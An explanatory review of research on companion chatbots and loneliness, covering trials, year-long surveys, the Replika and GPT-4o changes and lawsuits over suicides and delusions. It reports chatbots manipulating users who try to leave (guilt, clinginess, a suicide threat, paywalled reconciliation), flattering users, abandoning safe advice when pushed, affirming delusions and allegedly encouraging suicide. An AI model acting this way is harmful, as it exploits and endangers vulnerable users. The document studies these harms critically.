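A chatbot that seems helpful compared with doing nothing for 15 minutes may seem no better than another activity people enjoy. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health, or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

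Replika users expressed more desire for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. The researchers interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But the questions didn't specify human company, so the result could also mean that the conversations made people feel needier.

Users who attributed more human qualities to Replika were more likely to say that it had affected their relationships, usually for the better. However, their scores on the separate questionnaire about social health changed no more than other users' scores did. They may have been describing how fond they were of the chatbot rather than a real change in their social lives. Participants who were lonelier or had more mental health problems or lower self-esteem didn't report larger effects than others.

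The word games were also more habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the players who responded had kept playing after the trial ended, compared with 22% of the Replika users who had kept using the app. This is good evidence that most people paid by researchers to try Replika don't get hooked on it. It is weaker evidence about people who download a companion app because they want a companion.

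At the University of British Columbia (UBC), Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Talking to the chatbot was no more effective than writing the journal entry.

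De Freitas points out that the students had briefly met their human partners in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The earlier meeting and any lack of memory could have favoured the human partners. A fellow student might also introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot can't do. This advantage of human contact would matter less to someone who is housebound and has no such partner.

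A six-week trial among college students, which De Freitas co-wrote and describes in his review, had more encouraging results. Students given a wellness-oriented companion app became less lonely, felt more connected to their university and had better wellbeing than students without the app. The comparison group had no alternative activity, so some of the benefit could have come from having something new to do or from expecting it to help.

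Guingrich and Graziano also describe two earlier studies of attachment. In a five-week trial of 149 people, Chandra and colleagues encouraged some to discuss their feelings with a general assistant or similar chatbot for 10 minutes a day. These participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. In a three-week study of Mitsuku, an older chatbot, 118 people found it less socially attractive over time and told it less about themselves. The novelty apparently wore off, as later happened with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

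### Why the trials disagree

Many of the results are compatible because the researchers measured loneliness at different times. Suppose someone's loneliness score is 37 every evening, falls to 31 after a conversation and returns to 37 by the next day. Measurements just before and after each conversation will show relief every time, but measurements on the first and last mornings of the month will show no change. De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured the immediate effect, while Kirk and colleagues' health questionnaires measured the longer-term one.

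The comparison group matters just as much. The college students with the wellness app did better than students without it, but Replika did no better than word games and Sam did no better than a journal. These findings are compatible if a chatbot is one of several activities that help a little. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots mainly with one another, so their finding of no health benefit from relationship-seeking doesn't rule out a benefit over using no chatbot.

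Some trials were also too small to rule out modest benefits. The Replika trial had 155 people finish, so a simple comparison of its two groups would have had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would usually have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the drop that De Freitas and colleagues found after each conversation.

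Sam, Replika, a wellness app and ChatGPT also have different instructions and purposes. De Freitas and colleagues showed that changing GPT-4's instructions alone could determine whether it provided substantial relief or none. An average result across chatbots may therefore not describe any one product well.

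## Studies that follow users for a year

If frequent chatbot users are lonelier than other people, it may be because loneliness led them to chatbots rather than because chatbots made them lonelier. Year-long studies test for this by questioning the same people more than once. So far they offer fairly consistent evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots then leave them slightly worse off.

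### Separating the two directions

Suppose researchers measure chatbot use and loneliness in January and again in May. They can then estimate two equations:

loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × use in January + other factors

use in May = c × use in January + d × loneliness in January + other factors

The first equation compares people who were equally lonely in January. If b is above zero, those who used chatbots more in January were lonelier by May. The second compares people who used chatbots equally in January. If d is above zero, the lonelier ones went on to use chatbots more. Both b and d can be above zero, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

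These equations can still mislead. A shy person may report loneliness and heavy chatbot use in every survey, which can push b and d above zero even if loneliness and chatbot use don't affect each other. With three or more surveys, researchers can compare people with their own averages, so that b shows whether someone who used chatbots more than usual later felt lonelier than usual. This removes the influence of lasting traits, but not of events between surveys, such as losing a job. Surveys four months apart will also miss an effect that fades within a week.

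### Emotional isolation and social connection

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In any one survey, 26–30% had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions. Social use did not become more frequent over the year.

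The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. They asked people how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same four months. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more didn't become significantly less connected.

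Dunn's explanation, given in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, whereas a feeling of isolation comes and goes. That is plausible, but a single question is also a cruder measure than a full questionnaire. The analyses were exploratory, which makes chance findings more likely, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. The link from loneliness to later use is better supported because it appeared with both measures.

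The researchers also asked about major life events, such as break-ups, that might cause both loneliness and chatbot use. People felt less connected after a break-up but didn't use chatbots more. Break-ups therefore probably don't explain the results, but a gradual falling-out with friends still could.

### Character.AI users at one point in time

Two studies by another team looked at people who had already chosen a companion app. In the first, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

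People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, apparently by about half a standard deviation. The difference was larger among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more. Overall, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. One reason may be that the intensity scale measures enthusiasm as well as time, with items such as whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots.

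People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation, so some were probably unhappy before they started. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Diyi Yang, who leads the team, says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey results are equally consistent with that explanation and with lonely people seeking company.

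In addition, 237 participants donated their chats, 4,664 sessions in total. An automatic analysis found emotional and social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic roleplay in 68.0%. Some of these conversations were presumably fiction. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), includes a conversation classed as emotional support in which a user wants the strength "to carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a character in a story. People with lower well-being were more likely to donate, so the chats may not be typical.

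### Character.AI users a year later

The second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at first were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, and confided in them more. This fits the idea that people can slide into emotional use without intending to.

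To connect chatbot use with well-being, the researchers estimated two equations, leaving out here the adjustments for age, gender and similar factors:

later use = p × earlier use

later well-being = q × later use + r × earlier use + s × earlier well-being

Multiplying p by q gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the link between earlier use and later well-being that continued use accounts for. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

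| Type of use | Earlier use to later use (p) | Later use to later well-being (q) | Indirect effect (p × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Confiding in chatbots | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

These effects are very small. Judging by the spread of people's answers, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.04 points on the seven-point well-being scale. The scale averages six questions, so the average score would drop by that much if one person in four answered one question one point lower. By comparison, people who differed by one standard deviation in well-being at the start still differed by about 0.75 standard deviations a year later. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the indirect effects were somewhat larger, at −0.03 to −0.06.

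The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Earlier use had no significant link with later well-being except through continued use. The negative link comes mainly from q, which relates later use to later well-being, and the researchers measured both in the same survey. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month and turned to Character.AI in the eleventh would contribute to q just as much as someone whom the app had made depressed. The study also didn't estimate whether earlier well-being predicted later use, a link that Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures.

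Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by replacing later use with simulated values for the months between the surveys. The link with lower well-being remained, but it weakened as the simulated values relied more on the first survey. We would expect this weakening if some unhappy people had recently turned to chatbots, but also if only recent use affects well-being.

### People who did not return

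The follow-up lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but these averages cover different groups of people, so they don't show that users became less satisfied.

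To correct for this, the researchers used each person's first survey and Prolific record to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusted the results. The correction helps if the people who left resembled those with similar answers who stayed, but it can't account for changes after the first survey. If many people left because their lives had improved, or because they were too unwell to answer surveys, the results could be wrong in either direction.

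### Does time with chatbots replace time with people?

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower well-being by taking the place of human company. In the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on well-being of −0.02 standard deviations, about the same as for the other types of use.

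Lower in-person contact accounted for less than a third of the link between intensity of chatbot use and well-being (−0.02 of −0.08), so the estimates don't support the paper's summary, which describes it as the main explanation. The remaining −0.06 was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

The first survey had no question about time spent with people, so the study can't show that anyone's social life shrank. Someone who moves to a new town may see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other. People were also talking less before companion apps became common. The Association for Psychological Science describes recordings of more than 2,000 people, which suggest that the number of words spoken per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019.

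*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. Compared with a control group, people who stopped using AI became less lonely and socialised more. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but no more among those who spent more time on AI each day. If chatbots harmed people only by taking up their time, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from stopping. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of long-term users' routines.

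Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment from another paper that Dunn co-wrote, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them prepared for it with AI. They were more likely to have the conversation than people who had used AI for something unrelated.

### What Replika users post on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people's writing on Reddit changed after they first posted in a Replika forum. The researchers, led from Aalto University in Finland, collected posts by 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after that first post. They compared these users with people who posted about general assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI.

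Replika users may have been lonelier to begin with, so the researchers first matched people with similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. They then calculated a "difference in differences":

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

If lonely posts rose from 10 to 14 per 1,000 among Replika users and from 10 to 11 in the comparison group, the effect would be 4 minus 1, or 3 per 1,000. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and any change that affects everyone on Reddit equally.

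Automatic classifiers labelled posts that sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. Compared with the other groups, Replika users' lonely posts increased by about 4 to 6 per 1,000, and posts suggesting suicidal thoughts by about 6 to 14 per 1,000. The paper also reports relative differences of 63–106% for loneliness. These percentages are large because lonely posts are rare, so a few more in every 1,000 can nearly double their number.

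The paper's averages appear to show that lonely language rose by only about 3% among Replika users but fell by 30–47% in the comparison groups. Matching could produce this pattern even if Replika had no effect. To find film forum users who sounded as lonely as Replika users, the researchers may have had to choose many who were having an unusually bad year. Those people would tend to sound less lonely the next year anyway, while people with more lasting loneliness would not. The groups' trends looked similar beforehand, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

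Joining a forum about companionship also gives people a place to write about loneliness, so their posts could change even if their feelings didn't. Some Replika users were upset because the company abruptly removed the app's erotic roleplay during this period, not because daily use had harmed them. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first causal examinations of these effects at scale, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish true causality.

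The team also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, whose accounts show how the same product might displace one person's friendships but help another person keep theirs. One user said that Replika was "enough for me" and she no longer saw the need for friends. She had tried to put people first but usually ended up in bed, chatting with it. Another used a chatbot to rehearse what to say to a friend when their conversations kept fizzling out, and found that it helped.

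### Why short trials and year-long studies differ

In short trials, companion chatbots often relieved loneliness for a while but rarely changed it over several weeks. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but don't replace a proper meal. A conversation with a chatbot might comfort a woman but make her less likely to call her sister. One missed call would hardly matter, but after a year of them the sisters might have drifted apart. Yearly measurements would show this harm, which would be missed by measuring only her relief after each conversation.

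The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The Character.AI study found indirect effects of only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations over a year. The 21-day Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano was far too small to detect a difference of that size, and even the much larger trial by Kirk and colleagues couldn't rule one out. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues chatted for about five minutes a day, which may have been too little to affect them.

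Alternatively, chatbots may have little effect on most people's loneliness, and the year-long studies may mostly reflect lonely people turning to chatbots for company. This would explain why most of the apparent harm disappears in studies that use random assignment, which rules out reverse causation. It would not easily explain the experiment in which people became less lonely after giving up AI, or the link Folk and Dunn found between increased use and later isolation.

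Averages could also hide opposite effects. People who use a chatbot in addition to seeing friends might benefit a little, while those who use it instead of seeing friends might become lonelier. Trials that pay a broad range of people to chat for a few minutes would include few people in the second group, whereas surveys of committed users would include more.

A longer trial could test these explanations. Researchers could recruit people who already use companion apps, pay a random half to cut down for a year, and measure everyone's loneliness and time with other people each month. If the apps cause loneliness by displacing time with other people, those who cut down should first start seeing others more and then become less lonely. If neither happens, reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use the apps more, would better explain the link.

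## What happens when users leave or lose a companion

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may discover how attached she is only when she tries to stop or the company takes it away. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Users who try to leave also find out whether the product makes it hard to do so.

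### How apps respond to a goodbye

Many people just close a chatbot when they finish, but some say goodbye first. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and more often in longer ones. A company could use these messages to detect that someone is about to leave.

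The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
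| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers had expected to behave differently, would lower the average to 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few ignored the goodbye, and some replies used more than one tactic.

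These categories include some mild replies, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friendly host might say. The audit also can't show that companies planned the replies. The researchers chose popular characters on Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and users create many of those on Character.AI, so some may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be. But the result for Flourish suggests that a companion app can politely let people leave.

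The researchers next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and randomly assigned Jessie's reply. After an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them, they sent about 16 times as many messages (3.60) but stayed only 82 seconds longer (98 seconds). After the other four tactics, people sent an average of 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

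The researchers' analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely.

Guilt might affect someone more if they had talked to the same companion for a year. These participants had only just started talking to Jessie, and the researchers had decided when they should say goodbye.

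In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Needy and coercive replies raised these ratings, but the hint about one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations might therefore never notice a problem.

### Trying to break up

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended, some with difficulty. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When another woman tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, the character said it would kill itself if she did. She knew it wasn't a real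 person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

A user had based that character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the company may never have intended the threat, though its product still delivered it. The commercial benefit was more obvious in another case, where a participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay.

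Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to keep their users. The interviews and chats are good evidence of what the participants experienced, but weaker evidence of what the companies intended. The study also can't show how common such break-ups are, especially because the researchers recruited on social media and approached some people who had posted about their relationships.

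Nguyen, Li and colleagues published a taxonomy of relational risks in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), with 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They applied it to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after removing those that were purely roleplay. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm connected with the chatbot appeared in 10.5%.

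The behaviours behind the 63.2% include treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life, so the figure is not a rate of dependence. Only two conversations contained distress about the attachment itself, and only one showed a user returning compulsively. Such distress may be rare, or people may seldom express it while the companion is still available. Many of the chat histories were also too short to include a separation. Half of the histories with usable dates covered less than about two and a half hours.

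### Replika's change in 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide, without warning its users. Companions that had flirted now replied "let's change the subject". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half of users had designated their companion as a romantic partner. Some users called their companions "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

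De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts increased from about 23 per day before the app update to 141 per day afterwards. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Negativity did not increase similarly at the same time in 2022 or after a different Replika update, so this update probably caused the increase.

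However, the researchers did not compare the same people before and after. Total posts quadrupled, and some of the unhappy posts may have come from people who had rarely posted before. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it with losing their Replika.

The posts show that some users were badly affected by the change, but not what share were. They came from 3,784 people, fewer than 1 in 600 of Replika's 2.5 million active users, and people who post are not typical users. Those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it, but some of the most distressed may also have stayed silent.

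On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their original companions, including erotic roleplay.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also form this kind of attachment to general assistants. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users responded with more protests and petitions. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

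That is a small share, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure doesn't measure how many were attached to GPT-4o. Some people may have preferred it for writing, and users without a subscription could no longer choose it.

OpenAI was replacing an older model with more capable ones, but users can feel a loss even when an update is an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn. The average was 14 out of 100 if the update left the companion unchanged, 21 if it made the companion better at understanding language, and 40 if it also let the companion talk to thousands more people and fall in love with hundreds of them.

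### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Users can also lose a companion when the company behind it runs out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with assets and liabilities each estimated at $50 million to $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service would continue for now but would close if no suitable buyer came forward. It also linked to sources of support and explained how to download data or delete an account.

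A court approved the rules for an auction on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states and territories moved to block the sale over concerns about children's privacy. They say the company holds data from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

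Character.ai announced the winning bids on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, would buy the platform for more than $32 million. Its bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

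As of 5 December 2026, neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts would not transfer to the new owner, which protects their data but could cut them off from characters they care about.

Even adults who keep the service and their data may feel that they have lost someone if the new owner changes how the characters behave. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companion users in China during a change in regulation, reviews earlier research on such losses and concludes that keeping the service and data doesn't guarantee that users will feel they still have the same companion.

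### Grief, disappointment or withdrawal

Some users who lose a companion feel something like grief for a particular individual, for whom a substitute is little comfort. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn if they lost various things for ever. Their answers averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. These were predictions, and the researchers recruited participants through Replika's official forums with help from its chief executive, so the participants were probably more attached than most users. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of an actual loss, the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

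A lost companion, unlike a person who has died, can sometimes come back, as many did when Replika reversed its change. The Replika case also resembles rejection by a partner more than a death, because the companion was still there but would no longer flirt. Bereavement can affect people for years, but the Reddit data end less than four weeks after the change, so it is unclear how long the distress would have lasted.

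In other ways, users behaved like customers who had lost a favourite product. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321 after Replika's change, far outnumbering those about mental health. GPT-4o's users campaigned for the old version, much as Coca-Cola drinkers did when the company changed its recipe in 1985. In the survey of 120 Replika users, people expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more, on a measure that included whether life would have less meaning. Disappointment with a product explains part of the reaction, but probably not all of it.

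Nguyen and colleagues cite research reporting withdrawal and relapse among chatbot users. Drug withdrawal is a set of symptoms, such as anxiety, poor sleep and a strong wish to return to the drug, that can follow when a heavy user stops or cuts down. What chatbot users experience may or may not meet the clinical criterion for withdrawal.

People in drug withdrawal usually get relief from a similar drug. Replika and ChatGPT users could still chat for as long as they liked, but many wanted their old companion back. That looks more like grief than withdrawal, unless they had come to depend on the sexual content or the warmth, which the new version offered less of. Researchers could test this by giving people who had lost a companion an unfamiliar one that was equally warm. The new companion should help quickly if they had mainly missed the warmth, but much less if they were grieving for a particular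 companion.

### Removing a chatbot that people love

Companies can have good reasons to change or withdraw a chatbot that people are attached to. Replika was under pressure to protect children, and GPT-4o had a history of flattering its users, most noticeably after the April 2025 update. But the people who rely most on a harmful chatbot may suffer most when it disappears. Keeping it avoids that distress for now, but existing users remain exposed to the harm and new users become attached, so a later withdrawal could hurt more people.

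Replika's compromise was to restore the old version only for people who had already signed up. This prevents new attachments to the old version and spares existing users its loss, but it doesn't protect them if that version is bad for them. Existing users may also still mourn the change, even if they can reverse it. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine either that an update had made their companion cold or that their companion had stayed the same. Users who imagined a cold companion rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if they could return to the old version. The average was only 8 among users whose companion stayed the same and who had no option to return.

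A company withdrawing a chatbot can give notice, let people save their conversations and make sure the chatbot doesn't beg them to stay. Notice gives people time to say goodbye and arrange other support, and Replika's users didn't have that time. It doesn't prevent distress, though. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o, and users still protested.

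## Case reports and lawsuits: suicide, delusions and dangerous advice

Many lawsuits over suicides, delusions and dangerous advice concern GPT-4o, the model that some ChatGPT users protested to keep. Bereaved families and former users began suing chatbot companies in 2024, and doctors have published reports on some of their patients. These cases provide the most detailed evidence of serious harm, but they can't show how common it is.

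The complaint that starts a lawsuit gives one side's account. Chat logs quoted in a complaint are probably accurate, because the company usually has a copy and could expose a misquotation. But lawyers choose which passages to quote, and a court still has to decide whether those words caused a death. No jury has decided that question in any of the cases described here.

### Suicide

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. She also sued its founders and Google, which had invested in the product, according to the Daily Journal. The chat logs in her complaint show a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character exchanging romantic messages with him. When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot told him not to talk like that. In their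 last exchange, he asked what it would say if he could come home to it right now, and it urged him to do so.

Those last messages don't mention death, and a program continuing a love story could easily produce them. But a person who remembered his earlier messages would have had reason to worry. Garcia alleges that the company knowingly released a product dangerous to children. The company said it was heartbroken, added safety measures, and argued in court that the right to free speech protected its chatbot's output.

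In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims against Google and the founders, according to Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the lawsuit. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury never weighed the evidence.

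Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their main allegations, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), are that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours. Their complaint also quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend.

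OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in other messages, and someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be especially vulnerable to them. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines argue that the company could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family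 of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The full transcripts would help readers judge how typical the quoted passages are, but OpenAI submitted transcripts to the court under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In December 2025 the family chose to keep only a selected portion sealed, and OpenAI (2025) said it would accept the court's decision about the rest.

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, first used ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and games consoles. By 2024 she was asking it what to do about suicidal thoughts. She died by suicide in 2025, and her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT at first referred Alice to a crisis hotline or emergency services, but began to respond like a friend or therapist as OpenAI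 made the model sound more human. It allegedly criticised her partner, and agreed with her when she said that hotlines didn't help. The lawsuit quotes it as telling her, "Maybe this is just the end."

If the quotations are representative, the chatbot gave good advice but dropped it when the user objected, much as models in sycophancy tests give up correct answers. Kristie Carrier also alleges that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice used is no longer available.

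Adam Raine and Alice Carrier both told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but another 2026 lawsuit concerns a boy with no known history of mental illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, alleges that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That finding makes earlier illness a less likely explanation, although families and police often don't know how distressed a teenager was.

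His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is a Greek philosophical term for a life well lived, so the count means little without the sentences the words appeared in.

A San Francisco court is handling together most of the suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' suit, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding began with 12 cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026) and had grown to 33 by December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims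 multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

### Delusions

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. The review *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes the research on chatbots and psychiatric illness as limited but growing. Much of the direct evidence comes from individual cases.

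In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues published one of the most detailed case reports. Their patient, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania, came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her, "You're not crazy." She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

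She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication and restarted the stimulant while continuing to use chatbots intensively. Because these changes coincided, the case can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). According to Hoodline (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT told him a printer in the home was a surveillance device, and it cites screenshots and publicly posted videos of the conversations. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

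The estate's case is part of the proceeding in San Francisco. OpenAI argued that a separate federal suit over the two deaths overlapped too much with the state case. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve the whole dispute.

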